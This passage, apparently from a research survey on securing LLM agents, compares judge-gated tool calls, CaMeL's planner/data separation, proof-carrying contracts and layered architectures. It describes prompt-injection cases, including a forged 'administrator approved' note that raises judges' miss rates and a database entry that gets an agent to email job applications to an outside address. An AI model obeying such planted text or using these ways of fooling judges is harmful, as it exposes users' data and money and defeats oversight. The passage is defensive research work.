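The guarantee assumes that future violations look to the judge like the calibration examples. An attacker can change how an email looks to the judge without changing the email itself, for example by adding text to a tool result that the judge also reads. Ray's theorem measures this with η̄, the largest increase in the miss rate that a permitted change can cause at any threshold. Over H calls, a calibrated limit of δ on the risk rises to at most

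δ + H·η̄.

Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had approved the action. With a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Over 20 calls, even a 20-point increase puts the bound above 1, so it gives no guarantee. The experiment used one note and one threshold, so the worst case could be higher.

Calibration can account for an attack if someone proves an upper limit on η̄. The target for each call then becomes δ/H − η̄. In the example with 5% and 20 calls, the proven limit has to be below 0.25 percentage points, which is very far from the measured effect. A search for bad notes can't prove an upper limit because it finds only a lower limit on η̄.

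Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In 949 test episodes per setting, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 by stopping 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge stopped only 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24%, but 30 attacks succeeded.

In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. Logs recorded without a gate therefore aren't enough to determine how safe the agent will be with one. Baheri and Wei's certificate avoids this problem because it covers every way the agent might respond to a refusal.

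### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, so it doesn't need to recognize an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first, the planner, sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the whole task. The second reads the untrusted data but can't call tools.

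Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize an invoice and email the summary to an accountant. The planner writes a program that reads the invoice, passes it to the second model and sends the result. A hidden instruction in the invoice can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a payment, because the program contains no payment call.

Attackers can still change the values the program uses. If the user says "pay this invoice", the amount and account number may come from the attacker. CaMeL therefore labels each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A policy can then block a payment to an account number that came from an email, or block private data from being sent to a stranger. Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs, such as "if the invoice is overdue, pay it now".

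CaMeL requires more trust than a shield does, because it relies on the planner to write a suitable program. A hostile planner could include the payment from the start, and then only the policies on labelled values could stop it.

The guarantee also fails when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three such agents to send a summary of job applications to a colleague on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent treated the entry as untrusted, but copied it into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a user's request, and its planner added the email to its plan. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and hiding the values from the receiving agent's planner.

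On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Those attacks were fixed in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model improved after seeing which ones worked. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognize injections, had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the improved ones succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. It doesn't classify text by its wording, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker if CaMeL's policies are right.

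This protection makes agents slower and less likely to complete their tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lost another 3.2 points on average across all five. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced ordinary task success more than any other defence on four of their five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple prompts and filters.

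The loss occurs partly because the planner has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. Some requests can't work this way. If the user says "do everything on my to-do list", the planner needs to read the list to know which tools to use, but anyone who can edit the list could then choose the agent's actions. Such open-ended requests are also the most dangerous without a defence. The fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 88% of these cases, against at most 64% for more precise requests.

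### A proof for every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to prove that each call is safe before it runs. A contract states a condition C that must always hold, such as a spending limit. For each tool, a model lists every state that a call might produce, including the effects of outside events. Software called the Airlock then forms the statement to be proved:

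1. the tool's model covers the call;
2. C holds in every state that the call can produce, from every compliant state that fits what the agent can see.

The agent supplies a proof in Lean, and a small checker accepts or rejects it. A rejected call doesn't run.

Suppose a travel contract has a limit of 2,000 euros, the agent has already committed 1,900, and a booking service may add a fee of up to 10. A booking of 90 has a valid proof because the total can't exceed 2,000, but a booking of 91 has none because the total could reach 2,001. The same contract permits sending the user's passport only to the consulate. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to send it elsewhere, the Airlock rejects the call without needing to recognize the injection.

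The second requirement is very similar to condition 3 for a barrier function, with C in place of B ≥ 0 and the tool's possible responses in place of the pushes. A verifier for a barrier function has to prove the condition at every safe state in advance, whereas the Airlock needs a proof only for the current call. This avoids searching the whole state space, which makes full proofs take so much computation. Since the proof covers every listed response, it also holds against an attacker who chooses the response.

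Ciliberto and colleagues prove that C holds throughout execution for any agent, even a malicious one. They assume that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models include every possible outcome, and that the agent can act only through the Airlock. An incomplete tool model causes the same failure as a missing outcome in a shield. If a contract relies on a language model's opinion of a hotel, someone can influence that opinion by writing misleading reviews. The Airlock records the first opinion so that the agent can't keep asking for a more favorable one, but that opinion may still be wrong.

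They have not measured how much requiring proofs for calls reduces task completion or adds delay and expense. A safe call may lack a proof because the tool model is too cautious or the agent can't see enough of the state. Writing the contract is also difficult. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates permits a useless trip, even though every booking has a valid proof.

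A small experiment on a related system shows how much depends on the stated conditions. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, used Lean to check conditions before and after each action in a file system. The checks blocked 67% of 18 unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, and blocked no legitimate ones. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The unsafe actions that passed the checks did so because the conditions didn't cover what made them unsafe.

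### Whether an agent needs several layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can be enough. They use three layers, each of which assumes what the previous one guarantees. In their example, a robot visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, and would reject a visit during rest hours. The second checks the current situation, and would cancel a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movement, including the force of its arm.

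The argument depends on when each check can be made. Nobody can check whether a room is free before observing it, or whether a movement is safe before it begins. A single program could still run all three checks at the right moments. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would contain the three layers anyway, which makes the claim partly a matter of definition. The third layer also adds little for an assistant that only sends emails and payments. The more useful part of the argument is that someone should write down what each check assumes and what ensures that the assumption holds.

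If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

With 95% for each, the bound is 85%, even if the failures are not independent. A single attack may break several layers together if they run on the same language model, but failures that coincide leave more cases in which nothing fails. The greater danger is that the probabilities come from ordinary use. A layer that handles 99% of ordinary requests correctly may fail every time on one that an attacker has optimized, as Ray's fake approval note suggests.

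Layers help most against an attacker when one enforces an assumption that another needs. A shield that relies on the fact "the user has confirmed" is vulnerable to a forged confirmation in a file. The shield could use CaMeL's labels to check which confirmations came from the user. It could in turn limit the damage from a bad plan, which CaMeL doesn't prevent by itself.

Bensalem and colleagues do not measure their design's overhead. Each layer adds delay, so they limit the proposal to agents that have time to plan. They also leave open how to balance safety against usefulness, which matters because a layer could satisfy its safety guarantee by blocking every action.
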